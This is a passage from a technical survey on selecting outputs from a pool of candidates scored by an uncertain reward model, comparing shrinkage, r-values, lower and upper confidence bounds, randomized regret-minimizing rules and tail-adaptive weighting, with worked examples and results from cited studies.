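Choosing C instead of B lowers the expected reward by 0.29. Shrinkage has already reduced B's estimate from 1.6 to 1.28 to account for the size of its error, so subtracting sigma penalizes B again for the same uncertainty. Only a risk-averse goal can justify the second penalty.

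If the prior and the error sizes are right, the posterior means need no further correction for the optimizer's curse. Candidates with a posterior mean of 1.28 have an average true reward of 1.28. This remains true for candidates picked because they have the highest posterior mean, since the choice depends only on scores that the posterior already takes into account.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) constructs a case in which the second deduction is especially harmful. One option has a certain reward of 0, and all the others have a posterior mean of beta·sigma. Subtracting beta·sigma lowers the others' scores to 0, so they tie with the certain option even though they are better by beta·sigma on average. If their means were any lower, the rule would choose the certain option. The paper proves that the penalized rule can have far higher average regret (the gap between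 the best available reward and the reward of the choice) than choosing the largest posterior mean.

The argument against counting uncertainty twice fails if the designer's prior is wrong about uncertain outputs. An evaluator may be unsure about an output because it is strange, and strange outputs may be worse on average. If such outputs have a mean reward of −1 instead of 0, A's posterior mean is −0.08 rather than 0.62. An extra deduction for uncertainty then compensates for a prior mean that was too high. A designer can test for this by checking the true rewards of a sample of uncertain outputs.

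Gui and colleagues found that best-of-N can do even worse than random choice when the worst outputs have the noisiest scores. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation s, the log-probability of a very high score r is roughly −r²/(2s²), and the true reward changes it only by an amount proportional to r. At very high scores, the size of the error therefore matters more than the true reward, so the expected reward of the top scorer falls toward the bottom of the range as the pool grows. Their simulations used true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73. In four of the six settings with the most noise at low rewards, the reward of the chosen candidate had clearly declined by the time N reached 512, in one case by 1.94. In all six settings with the most noise at high rewards, the largest pool gave the best result.

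The right amount of shrinkage also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Gui and colleagues show that when rewards are bounded and errors are independent of them, the expected reward behind an extreme score approaches the maximum if the errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, it levels off below the maximum. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, it falls back to the average m, because a huge score is then most likely the result of a huge error. A fixed shrinkage factor therefore overestimates the reward behind extreme scores when the tails are this heavy.

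### When all scores are equally precise

If all candidates share the same prior and the same error size, they also share the same shrinkage factor, so their posterior means have the same order as their raw scores. A classical theorem shows, without assuming a prior, that choosing the highest score is the best permutation-invariant rule for Gaussian scores of equal precision, whatever the true rewards are. A rule is permutation-invariant if renumbering the candidates does not affect which of them it selects. This excludes rules such as "always keep the first output", which no other rule can beat when the first output happens to be the best. The theorem holds for expected reward, for the chance of finding the best candidate, and for any other goal that favours higher rewards and does not depend on the numbering. Bahadur proved the first version in 1950, and later versions came from Goodman,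 Lehmann and Eaton (1967), in *Some Optimum Properties of Ranking Procedures*.

Some procedures first test whether the candidates differ significantly and, if they don't, spread the choice over several of them. As Gu and Koenker (2023) note in *Invidious Comparisons*, Bahadur's result implies that simply taking the highest score is better under his assumptions.

A comparison of two candidates shows why equal precision matters. Suppose one of them has true reward a and the other a lower reward b, with both assignments equally likely beforehand. After scores r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the higher, the odds that the first candidate is the better one are

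exp[(a − b)·(r₁ − r₂) / s²]

This is always greater than 1, so the higher score is the better bet for any a and b. With unequal error sizes, the odds become

exp{(a − b)·[(r₁ − c)/s₁² − (r₂ − c)/s₂²]}, where c = (a + b)/2

Whether A or B is more likely to be the better output depends on c, the unknown midpoint of their true rewards. A is more likely to be better if c is above 1.55, and B if c is below it. The scores and error sizes are therefore not enough to choose between them without some prior knowledge of how good outputs tend to be.

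Gupta and Miescke (1986), in *On the Problem of Finding the Largest Normal Mean under Heteroscedasticity*, derive this expression. They also prove that choosing the highest of k scores is guaranteed to find the best candidate at least as often as a random choice, which has probability 1/k, only if all scores are equally precise. With the error sizes of the example pool, if the true rewards are almost equal and C's is slightly the highest, C gets the highest score about 25% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. When three or more true rewards are close together, measuring the best candidate more precisely lowers its chance of getting the highest score.

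Gupta and Miescke found no replacement for plain best-of-N that is best for all true rewards. They confirm that a designer who has a prior and wants the lowest average regret should choose the candidate with the highest posterior mean. They also find that plain best-of-N is right despite unequal errors when tau² is the same multiple of s² for each candidate, because the shrinkage factors are then equal. In that case, the candidates with noisier scores also vary more in true reward.

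### Raw scores, test statistics and r-values

A common way to allow for unequal precision is to divide each score by its error size, as in a significance test. This gives 1.3 for A, 3.2 for B and 10 for C. But the ratio measures how strong the evidence is that a reward exceeds 0, not how large the reward is. C ranks first because its reward is almost certainly above 0, even though that reward is almost certainly close to 1.

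Fu, Gang and colleagues show in *Heterocedasticity-Adjusted Ranking and Thresholding for Large-Scale Multiple Testing* that the ratio of score to error size also discards information. In their example, a tenth of the candidates have a true value of 2 and the rest have 0. A ratio of 4 can come from a score of 2 with an error size of 0.5, which matches a true value of 2 exactly, or from a score of 8 with an error size of 2, which fits neither true value well. With the same share of false selections, the best rule that uses only the ratio found 7.2% of the candidates with a true value of 2, while the best rule that uses the score and error size separately found 10.5%.

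Ranking by raw scores and ranking by test statistics are biased in opposite directions. In *Ranking and Selection in Large-Scale Inference of Heteroscedastic Units*, Gang, Fu and colleagues (2023) looked for the 20 schools with the largest gaps in passing rates between socioeconomically advantaged and disadvantaged students. Ranking by the observed gap selected too many schools with large standard errors, while ranking by statistical significance selected too many with small ones. Ranking by posterior mean also selected too many schools with small standard errors.

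Shrinkage moves noisy candidates close to the average, so few of them reach the top, even if just as many of them are excellent. This is acceptable if the goal is to maximize expected reward, because the designer can't tell which noisy candidates are the excellent ones. It is a defect if the goal is a top list that matches the true one as closely as possible.

Henderson and Newton (2016) developed r-values for that goal in *Making the cut*. To list the top share alpha of all candidates, their method calculates each candidate's posterior probability of truly belonging to that share and lists those with the highest probabilities. It repeats this for every possible list length. A candidate's r-value is the smallest alpha at which it makes the list, so lower r-values are better. Under some regularity conditions, no other ranking has a greater expected overlap with the true top list at any length.

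For Gaussian beliefs, a candidate makes the list if mu + u·sigma is at least the true reward needed to belong to the top share alpha. The number u depends on alpha and on how the error sizes vary. It is positive whenever the last candidate admitted has less than an even chance of belonging. A positive u favors uncertain candidates, because a noisy candidate with a middling posterior mean is more likely to be exceptional than a precise one with the same mean.

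The example pool shows how far the orders can differ. With m = 0 and tau = 1, A has a 21% chance of being in the top tenth of outputs, B has a 50% chance and C has a 0.2% chance.

| Ranking by | Order |
|---|---|
| Raw score | A, B, C |
| Score divided by error size | C, B, A |
| Posterior mean | B, C, A |
| Chance of belonging to the top tenth | B, A, C |

Henderson and Newton tested r-values on free throws from the 2013–14 NBA season. The 461 players who took at least one free throw made 75.6% of their attempts overall. Thirteen players never missed, but their median number of attempts was four, compared with 82 for the league. Shrinking a percentage works like adding imaginary attempts to each player's record. The prior fitted to these data adds about 20.5 attempts, of which 15.1 are successful.

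| Player | Made / attempted | Raw percentage | Posterior mean | Rank by raw percentage | Rank by posterior mean | Rank by r-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Muscala | 14 / 14 | 100.0% | 84.4% | 7 (tied) | 34 | 8 |
| Brian Roberts | 125 / 133 | 94.0% | 91.3% | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Ray Allen | 105 / 116 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 25 | 8 | 7 |
| Kevin Durant | 703 / 805 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 45 | 13 | 22 |

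A coach who needs one free throw made should choose Durant over Muscala, because Durant's expected success rate is higher. But someone listing the players most likely to be among the league's best shooters should put Muscala first, because his true rate could well be above 90% and Durant's almost certainly isn't.

Henderson and Newton also ranked the players at the end of December, when Roberts had made all 18 of his attempts. The r-value put him second and the posterior mean put him twelfth. He finished the season with the highest percentage among players who made at least 125. One player is weak evidence, but they also simulated true abilities consistent with the full season's data. In these simulations, the mid-season r-values identified the best shooters more accurately than raw percentages or posterior means.

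The drawback of r-values for best-of-N is that their criterion, overlap with a true top list, doesn't account for the size of a mistake. Choosing an output that narrowly misses the top tenth counts the same as choosing a terrible one.

### Selection as a joint decision

Gu and Koenker treat the selection of several candidates as one joint decision, following an idea of Herbert Robbins. In Robbins's example, each true value is either +1 or −1, and each reading has a standard error of 1. With only one reading, the rule with the best worst-case performance is to guess +1 if the reading is positive and −1 if it is negative. Many readings make it possible to estimate the share of true values that are +1. If that share is 90%, the best rule is to guess +1 unless the reading is below −1.1. The other readings help because they show what kind of population a reading comes from, even though they contain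 no information about its error.

Shrinkage uses the rest of the pool in the same way, through m and tau. Gu and Koenker estimate the whole distribution of true values from the readings, without assuming it is a bell curve. They then select the candidates with the highest posterior probability of belonging to the top share alpha, while limiting both the number selected and the expected share of wrong selections.

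When the scores are equally precise, this probability and the posterior mean provably rank the candidates identically. When precision varies, the choice of probability matters. In one example, 5% of candidates have a true value of 5, and the rest have true values of −1 or 0.5. Under the same limits on selection, ranking by the probability of a value above 0 found 39% of the top group, while ranking by the probability of belonging to the top 5% found 69%.

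The difference between raw scores and shrinkage can be much smaller. In a simulation modelled on data about teachers in Los Angeles, Gu and Koenker looked for the lowest 1% of teachers, selecting the same number with each rule. They found 69.9% of them with raw estimates, 72.6% with shrinkage using a Gaussian prior, and only 37.4% with significance tests. They also selected the 4% of 3,230 American dialysis centres that seemed to have the highest mortality. The estimated share of wrong selections was 54.4% with raw estimates, 52.1% with Gaussian shrinkage and 51.7% with their own method.

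Noise limits how accurate any ranking rule can be. When the errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, slightly more than half of those selected for the top tenth don't belong there, even if the rule's designer knows the exact distribution of true values. If the error variance is cut to a fifth, about 30% of those selected don't belong.

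## Lower confidence bounds: subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty

The most common cautious index subtracts a fixed multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated reward. It is called the lower confidence bound, or LCB:

index = mu − beta·sigma, with beta > 0

Subtracting a larger multiple, beta, of the uncertainty makes the choice more cautious. For Gaussian beliefs, the lower confidence bound is also a quantile, but researchers usually justify it by its regret guarantees.

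The pool is again A (2.0, 1.5), B (1.6, 0.5) and C (1.0, 0.1), where each pair is (mu, sigma). The rule picks A for beta below 0.4, B for beta between 0.4 and 1.5, and C for any larger beta, which are the same switch points as for quantiles. In general, a more certain candidate scores higher than a less certain one with a higher mean once beta exceeds the difference in their means divided by the difference in their sigmas.

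If all candidates have the same sigma, the rule subtracts the same amount from each score, so the ranking stays the same for any beta. Even when an evaluator is very unsure about every answer to a hard prompt, the rule can change their ranking only if the evaluator is more unsure about some answers than others. If the sigmas range only from 0.50 to 0.55, a beta of 1 can overturn a lead of at most 0.05.

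Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choice. Neither does doubling every reward, because mu and sigma double together. A designer can therefore keep the same beta when the units change, but would have to rescale gamma in the exponential-utility rule. If beta is large enough, the rule chooses the candidate with the smallest sigma, no matter how low its mean is.

### What the penalty guarantees

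Suppose that each candidate's true reward R lies within a distance b of its estimate, where b = beta·sigma. Let * mark the truly best candidate and c the candidate with the highest lower bound. Then

R* − R_c ≤ R* − (estimate_c − b_c) ≤ R* − (estimate* − b*) ≤ 2b*

The first step holds because c's true reward is at least its lower bound. The second holds because c has the highest lower bound, so replacing that bound with the best candidate's cannot decrease the difference. The third holds because the best candidate's true reward is at most b* above its estimate. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality a folklore result.

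The same reasoning gives a limit of b* + b_c for choosing the highest estimate and 2b_c for choosing the highest upper bound. Only the LCB limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the chosen candidate's reward is. This guarantee is strong when the evaluator can estimate the best candidate's reward precisely, but it weakens if that candidate is an unusual output that the evaluator can't judge well.

### Choosing from a fixed set of measurements

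Xiao and colleagues study a designer who must choose one of k options using only measurements that already exist. Option i has nᵢ noisy measurements, and its index is

index = average measurement + alpha/√nᵢ

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the error size s after nᵢ measurements is 1/√nᵢ, which is 0.5 for four measurements and 0.1 for 100. A negative alpha gives an LCB, and a positive alpha gives an upper confidence bound, or UCB, which favours uncertain options. An alpha of zero means choosing the highest average. The penalty applies to a raw score rather than a posterior mean because there is no prior.

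*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) motivates the LCB with two options, one with a true reward of 1 and many measurements, the other with a true reward of 0 and a single measurement. Treat the first reward as known exactly. The neutral rule picks the wrong option whenever the single measurement comes out above 1, which happens 16% of the time. More data on the first option can't reduce this. A penalty of two error sizes nearly eliminates the mistake, but the picture reverses if the rarely measured option is the better one:

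| Rule | Wrong choices if the rarely measured option is worse by 1 | Wrong choices if it is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LCB, alpha = −2 | 0.1% | 84% |
| Neutral, alpha = 0 | 16% | 16% |
| UCB, alpha = +2 | 84% | 0.1% |

Xiao and colleagues prove that worst-case analysis can't separate these rules. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they write n_min for the number of measurements of the least-measured option. Whatever rule the designer uses, some set of true rewards gives it an average regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min. In the other direction, every alpha between −√(2 log(k/δ)) and +√(2 log(k/δ)) keeps the average regret below

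12·√(log(k/δ) / n_min)

where δ is a number that depends on k and n_min. The two limits differ only by a constant and a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all come close to the best possible worst case. The result holds even if a designer uses a different alpha for each option. The worst case always involves the least-measured option, because the data can't reveal whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the others.

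This result describes how fast regret shrinks as data accumulate, but the rules still differ in ways that matter in small samples. In the two-option example, with gaps of at most 1 between the true rewards, the worst average regret is 0.17 for the neutral rule and 0.84 for the other two. With ten options, the limit above falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when every option has about 440 measurements, whereas a reward model that scores each output once provides one measurement per option.

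### When each rule does well

More detailed limits take into account which options have many measurements. Number the options from best to worst, let gapᵢ be the difference in reward between the best option and option i, and let L = log(k/δ). Apart from a small added δ, the average regret is at most the smallest value, over all i, of the following expressions:

| Rule | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|
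| LCB | gapᵢ + √(8L/nᵢ) |
| UCB | gapᵢ + the largest √(8L/nⱼ) among options j worse than i |
| Neutral | gapᵢ + √(2L/nᵢ) + the largest √(2L/nⱼ) among options j worse than i |

The limit for the lower confidence bound (LCB) is small if just one good option has many measurements. For the upper confidence bound (UCB) limit to be small, there must be a good option such that every worse option has many measurements, since otherwise a bad option might look promising. The neutral rule needs both conditions for its limit to be small.

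Simulations with 100 options confirmed this. The LCB had the lowest regret when the data contained many measurements of the best or tenth-best option and few of the rest. The UCB had the lowest regret when the best option, or the ten best, had very few measurements and the others had many.

Xiao and colleagues give one reason to expect the first situation more often. Suppose that m of the k options, chosen at random, have unlimited measurements and the others have one each. The LCB limit is then lower than the UCB limit unless the m well-measured options are exactly the m worst, which has a probability of 1 in 252 when k = 10 and m = 5. In simulations with two options, the LCB and the UCB were each best in half the cases. As the number of options grew, the share of cases in which the LCB was best approached 100%.

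The argument depends on precision being unrelated to quality. In best-of-N, a reward model may well score ordinary outputs more precisely than excellent ones, which would reduce the LCB's advantage. The advantage is larger if the model's scores are precise for good outputs and uncertain for strange bad ones.

No rule can be close to the best in every case. Xiao and colleagues prove this with two options and two cases, one where the first option is better and one where the second is. In each case, a rule that leans toward the better option does extremely well. Any single rule must therefore have much higher regret than one of these two rules in at least one case, and the ratio grows without limit as data accumulate. This ratio has little practical importance, though, because all the regrets in the proof are tiny when the gap between the options is at least 0.5 and the data are plentiful, as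 they are in these cases.

### Criteria that favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then look for a standard by which the LCB does better than the other rules. They divide a rule's regret by the difficulty of the case, defined as the average error a good estimator would make in predicting the best option's reward if the best option were already known. For the LCB, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of measurements. For the neutral rule and the UCB, it can exceed that bound by any factor.

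This criterion fits the LCB closely because it allows high regret when the best option has few measurements, which is exactly when the LCB does badly. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterization of pessimism, which works well when the data are informative about the best option.

Another standard is whether a new rule does worse than the existing practice that produced the data. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) use as their baseline a policy that picks each option as often as it appears in the data. Let nᵢ be the number of measurements of option i, and n_min the smallest of these. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a single choice by the UCB can fall short of the baseline by 1/√n_min, and one by the LCB by at most the sum of the √nᵢ divided by the total number of measurements. With 1,000 measurements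 spread evenly over ten options, both bounds are 0.1. If one option has 991 measurements and the other nine have one each, the bound is 1 for the UCB and 0.04 for the LCB.

In best-of-N, the comparable baseline is roughly an ordinary output of the language model, provided the reward model was trained on such outputs. A company that mainly wants to avoid making its product worse therefore has a stronger case for using the lower confidence bound than a company that wants the best output in the pool.

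### Uncertain options can turn out well

A cautious estimate of reward doesn't always lead to a cautious choice. In the example pool, suppose each true reward lies within two sigmas of mu:

| Choice | Lowest possible reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The LCB with beta = 2 keeps C, which has the highest guaranteed reward. But A's reward could be as high as 5.0, so someone who keeps C could miss out on 4.2. A designer who wants to limit the largest possible regret should keep A, the most uncertain candidate.

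Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh develop this objection in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*. They measure regret by the level it stays below with a given posterior probability, such as 90%. Suppose one option has a certain reward of 0 and another has a mean of 1 and a sigma of 1. Any beta above 1 makes the LCB choose the certain option. The 90% regret level is 2.28 for that option and 0.28 for the uncertain one.

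Their theorem extends this to the case described earlier, in which a certain reward of 0 ties under the LCB with k − 1 independent options of mean beta·sigma. It assumes that the rule breaks the tie in favour of the certain option. The level of regret is then at least (beta + κ)·sigma, where κ depends only on the number of options and the required probability. Choosing the highest mean keeps it below

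√2·√(2 log(k/δ))·sigma

where δ is the permitted probability of a larger regret. This limit doesn't contain beta, so the LCB's disadvantage grows without limit as beta increases. With ten uncertain options and a probability of 90%, the theorem gives at least (beta + 2.03)·sigma for the LCB and at most 4.34·sigma for the highest mean.

The regret levels are (beta + 2.31)·sigma for the certain option and about 2.98·sigma for an uncertain one. The uncertain option therefore has lower regret only if beta is above about 0.67, so the theorem is an argument against large penalties but not against every penalty.

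Petrik and colleagues agree that choosing the highest mu is the right rule for minimizing average regret, and that choosing the highest LCB is the right rule for maximizing a quantile of reward. Their own goal is to keep regret low with high probability, which generally requires a different rule from either of these.

### Choosing at random to limit regret

For that goal, Petrik and colleagues propose BRMOB, an algorithm that assigns a probability to each option instead of picking one. For each option, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the option's lead over the average reward under those probabilities, then adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean to get a high estimate of the lead. BRMOB chooses the probabilities that make the largest of these estimates as small as possible. Further steps can tighten the estimates by dividing the permitted error probability unevenly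 among the options.

Mixing options can reduce regret. If two options have independent rewards, each with mean 0 and sigma 1, a designer who commits to one has a 90% chance of keeping regret below 1.81. Using each option half of the time gives an average reward halfway between the two, and lowers the 90% bound on the regret of that average to 1.16.

Randomizing helps by averaging over repeated choices between the same options. A user who receives only one output gets one of the two rewards, not their average, so the 90% level for that user is still 1.81. Best-of-N usually returns one output per prompt, so randomizing protects the system's average on a repeated prompt more than it protects any single user.

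Petrik and colleagues tested BRMOB on simulated problems with 5 to 100 options and a required probability of 90%, averaging the results over 100 runs. BRMOB had lower regret than the other methods, especially when uncertainty was large, although it did less well when there were many more options than unknown parameters. Choosing the option with the highest mean did much better than FlatOPO, an LCB algorithm from earlier work.

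FlatOPO is easy to beat with its standard formula, which sets beta to √(5d·log(1/δ)) for a problem with d unknown parameters. That gives 7.6 for d = 5 and 24 for d = 50, far more than a 90% guarantee for a single option requires. But Petrik and colleagues also tried other values of beta and found none for which FlatOPO beat choosing the highest mean. The simulations measured regret under the same posterior that the algorithms used, so every algorithm had the correct probabilities for the uncertain options. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when an evaluator scores uncertain outputs too highly, which is the main worry with reward hacking.

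### Adjusting caution to each prompt

A single beta applies the same caution to every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the caution separately for each prompt, using the pattern of scores in its pool. Their method doesn't need an uncertainty number for each candidate. It draws one output from the pool at random, giving higher scores more weight, and becomes more cautious by making the weights more equal. For a score r between 0 and 1, the weight is

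[1 + (a − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(a − 1))

Here λ is a fixed positive number, and a lies between 1 and 2. As a approaches 1, the weight approaches exp(r/λ), which gives soft best-of-N. That rule becomes ordinary best-of-N as λ approaches zero. At a = 2 the weight is 1 + r/λ, which rises linearly with r. With λ = 0.1, an output with a score of 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.5 when a is close to 1, 2.9 times as likely when a = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely when a = 2. Hsu and colleagues call best-of-N optimistic, though it corresponds to the neutral rule in Xiao and colleagues' terms.

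How cautious to be depends on how common scores near the maximum are. Hsu and colleagues assume that the share of outputs scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where κ is a positive number that differs between prompts. If κ = 0.5, only 1% of outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum, which they call a light tail. If κ = 2, the share is 32%, which they call a heavy tail. These tails describe the distribution of scores and are separate from the heavy-tailed errors that make extreme scores untrustworthy.

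The theory compares the gain in score with the damage from scoring errors. The damage is the typical size of the errors multiplied by a measure of how unequal the weights are. When high scores are common, an average output already scores close to the maximum, so choosing more aggressively can gain little. Unequal weights still increase the damage, and with λ = 0.1 the increase is 121 times as large for the exponential weights as for the straight-line weights, so pessimism is the better policy. When high scores are rare, the damage is about the same for both kinds of weights, but the exponential weights are better at picking out the high-scoring outputs. These conclusions come from comparing upper limits on regret at very large and very small values of κ, so they are less certain for prompts with values in between.

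To estimate κ, Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It takes the K highest scores and compares their distances from the maximum with that of the next score down:

estimated κ = average of log[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍i₎)] over the K highest scores

Suppose K = 3 and the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Their distances from 1 are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so the three ratios are 10, 4 and 2, and the average logarithm is 1.46. If the highest scores are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50, the estimate is only 0.17. The method then sets

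a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is typically the median estimate across prompts. With κ₀ = 0.5, the first pool gets a = 1.75 and the second gets a = 1.25.

The estimate depends on where the maximum is. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the constant C(x) for each prompt. Lowering every score in the first pool by 0.1 changes no predicted comparison, but it reduces the estimated κ from 1.46 to 0.67 and makes the rule less cautious. The estimate is also noisy in small pools. Hsu and colleagues set K to about √N, which gives a standard error of roughly 18% of κ for N = 1,024 and 38% for N = 50.

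They tested the method on grade-school math, competition math, and college mathematics and chemistry questions, using three language models and four reward models, with N from 1 to 1,024. They also tested it on open-ended instructions, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. With best-of-N and soft best-of-N, true quality often fell at large N. The straight-line weights avoided this but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher true quality than the straight-line weights, without declining at large N.

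Its advantage varied between combinations of model, reward model and dataset. It beat all the alternatives with Mistral-7B and a Gemma reward model on competition math, but only matched best-of-N with Llama-3-3B and a Llama reward model on the college questions. With Gemma-2-2B on grade-school math, it behaved almost like the straight-line weights. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate their sizes. The results are good evidence that the right amount of caution differs between prompts, but the paper doesn't test whether an uncertainty estimate for each candidate would help further.

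### When every candidate might be bad

A more extreme form of pessimism gives each candidate the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns to it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study this rule in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, where every response is either acceptable (reward 1) or unacceptable (reward 0). A reward function is plausible if it agrees with all the training data.

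The pessimistic rule works if the responses have a known order from safest to riskiest and only the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable is unknown. If any response in the pool is acceptable, the safest one must be too, and the rule selects it.

But it fails in another simple case. Suppose every prompt has the same two possible responses. The first is acceptable on every prompt except possibly one, where only the second is acceptable. On the other prompts, the second may or may not be acceptable. Now a prompt arrives that was not in the training data. It could be an ordinary prompt on which only the first response is acceptable, or the exception. Each response gets a reward of 0 from some plausible reward function, so the pessimistic reward is 0 for both and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

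Yet the problem is easy, because always choosing the first response fails on at most one prompt. The pessimistic rule doesn't favour the first response because it scores each response separately by its worst case, however unlikely that case is. Averaging over the plausible reward functions would favour the first response, as long as the average doesn't give too much weight to the possibility that this prompt is the exception.

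Hanneke and colleagues solve the general problem by learning to compare responses in pairs and choosing the one with the most wins. If all comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable responses are correct, every acceptable response beats all the unacceptable ones. An unacceptable response can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has fewer wins than any acceptable response.

### Setting beta

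In theory, a designer chooses beta according to how strong a guarantee they want. As with quantiles, a beta of 1.28 gives a single Gaussian candidate's bound a 90% probability of holding. A beta of 3 raises this to 99.87%, the figure that *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) gives for its cautious rule. The paper warns that this probability applies to one fixed action, while its algorithm compares several hundred actions and picks the one with the highest bound.

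If the posterior is exactly right, picking the winner afterwards does no harm, for the same reason that correct posterior means need no further adjustment. The warning matters for raw scores, and for evaluators whose uncertainty is right only on average across outputs. A designer can then ask for all N lower bounds to hold at once, which takes a larger beta. One way is to divide the permitted error probability δ equally among the candidates and use the exact Gaussian quantile. Another is the formula √(2 log(N/δ)) from Xiao and colleagues, which also covers some noise that isn't Gaussian. For a 90% guarantee, the two methods give:

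| Method | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantile | 1.28 | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| √(2 log(N/δ)) | 2.15 | 3.19 | 3.96 |

For the three candidates in the example pool, the Gaussian method gives a beta of 1.83, so C is selected. A larger pool requires a larger penalty, but the potential gain also rises. Yu and colleagues show that if true rewards are Gaussian, the best of N outputs is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The penalty therefore grows at about the same rate as the benefit of generating more outputs.

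Some designers need the guarantee that a lower bound provides. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) chooses the policy with the highest lower bound on its benefit, which gives the designer a figure that the benefit will exceed with a stated probability. In *Certified Decisions* (2025), Andrews and Chen argue more generally that the purpose of statistical inference is to provide such guarantees. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to best-of-N, using a lower bound at a chosen significance level. It proves an upper bound on regret that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. That rate alone doesn't justify a penalty for uncertainty, because Xiao and colleagues found almost the same worst-case rate with and without one.

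Designers often choose beta by trial, and the values that work can be much smaller than the theoretical ones. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares mu − 0.75·sigma with mu alone in a simulated problem where one action has little data. With the smallest dataset, the algorithm chose that action 49% of the time without the penalty and 23% with it, and the penalty raised average performance by 0.053. With the largest dataset, the algorithm rarely chose the action under either rule, and the gain was only 0.004.

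Beta also has to be chosen by trial and error when the uncertainty number isn't in units of reward, as with a squared prediction error, because beta then doesn't correspond to a confidence level. The same applies when an evaluator's sigmas are all too small. If they are half the correct size, a beta of 2 gives only the protection that a beta of 1 should.

If the goal is the highest average reward, a correct posterior mean needs no penalty. So if a clearly positive penalty coefficient works best on prompts with known true rewards, that suggests mu is too high for uncertain outputs. The designer can correct mu directly or keep the penalty as an approximate correction. Experiments with best-of-N have mostly kept the penalty.

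## Quantile rewards and the goal of winning comparisons

A lower confidence bound depends on the distances between rewards, which comparison data only partly justify. Some researchers avoid relying on these distances by replacing each score with its rank among typical outputs for the same prompt. The natural goal on that scale is the win rate, the probability that the chosen output is better than a random output from a reference model. Maximizing win rate is a reason to avoid uncertainty even when mu is correct, unlike maximizing expected reward.

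### Three meanings of "quantile" and "calibrated"

Papers on reward models use these two words for different things. In the example pool, the belief about candidate A's reward has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. We assume that the rewards of the reference model's outputs for this prompt follow the standard normal distribution.

- A quantile reward is the share of reference outputs that score lower. A score of 2.0 beats 98% of them, so A's quantile reward is 0.98. Some papers call this a calibrated reward.
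- A quantile of the belief describes the doubt about A alone. The 10th percentile is 0.08 in units of reward, whatever else the reference model writes. This is the quantity that a designer maximizes to get a guaranteed level of reward.
- Calibration of probabilities describes an evaluator's record over many outputs. If an evaluator gives many answers a 70% chance of being correct, about 70% of them should be correct.

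Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate quantiles of a belief and then check whether the probabilities are calibrated. A process reward model scores a solution while the language model is still writing it. Systems often treat this score as the probability p that the finished solution will be correct, but the scores tend to be too high. To measure p, Ma and colleagues stopped solutions at various steps, let the language model finish each one several times, and recorded the share of correct endings. They then trained a network that takes the score and the process reward model's internal features and returns a whole distribution for p. The network can give any quantile, and a higher quantile never has a lower value. Quantile regression, the older method, learns a fixed set of quantiles separately and sometimes puts them in the wrong order.

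The table shows how much each method reduced the error of the raw scores, averaged over six language models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Calibration error measures the gap between predicted and observed success rates among solutions with similar predictions.

| Measure and test problems | Ma and colleagues' method | Quantile regression |
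|---|---|---|
| Brier score, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 24.7% |
| Calibration error, MATH-500 | 69.5% | 47.1% |
| Brier score, AIME | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| Calibration error, AIME | 51.6% | 25.2% |

The MATH-500 figures include problems from the training data. The AIME problems were all new and came from a harder competition, and large errors remained on them. For one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the calibration error fell only from 0.77 to 0.42. The method's performance also depends on the process reward model. With ReasonEval-7B as the scorer, the method worsened the Brier score of one Qwen model on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

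Ma and colleagues use the beliefs to decide how many solutions to generate. If each solution has a known probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N solutions is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is uncertain, they average this expression over the belief and choose the smallest N that reaches a target. For a target of 90%, four solutions are enough if p is certainly 0.5. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its mean is still 0.5, but the system needs 16 solutions. With raw scores, the number of solutions hardly changed as the target rose. With the corrected beliefs, two of the stronger language models came close to their best MATH-500 accuracy using about a tenth of the maximum of 64 solutions.

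The system still returns the solution with the highest raw score, so in these experiments the beliefs affect the size of the candidate pool but not its ranking. They could change the ranking in principle, because the correction depends on each solution's internal features as well as its score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the best choice would then be the one with the highest average p, however uncertain p is.

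### Estimating a quantile reward

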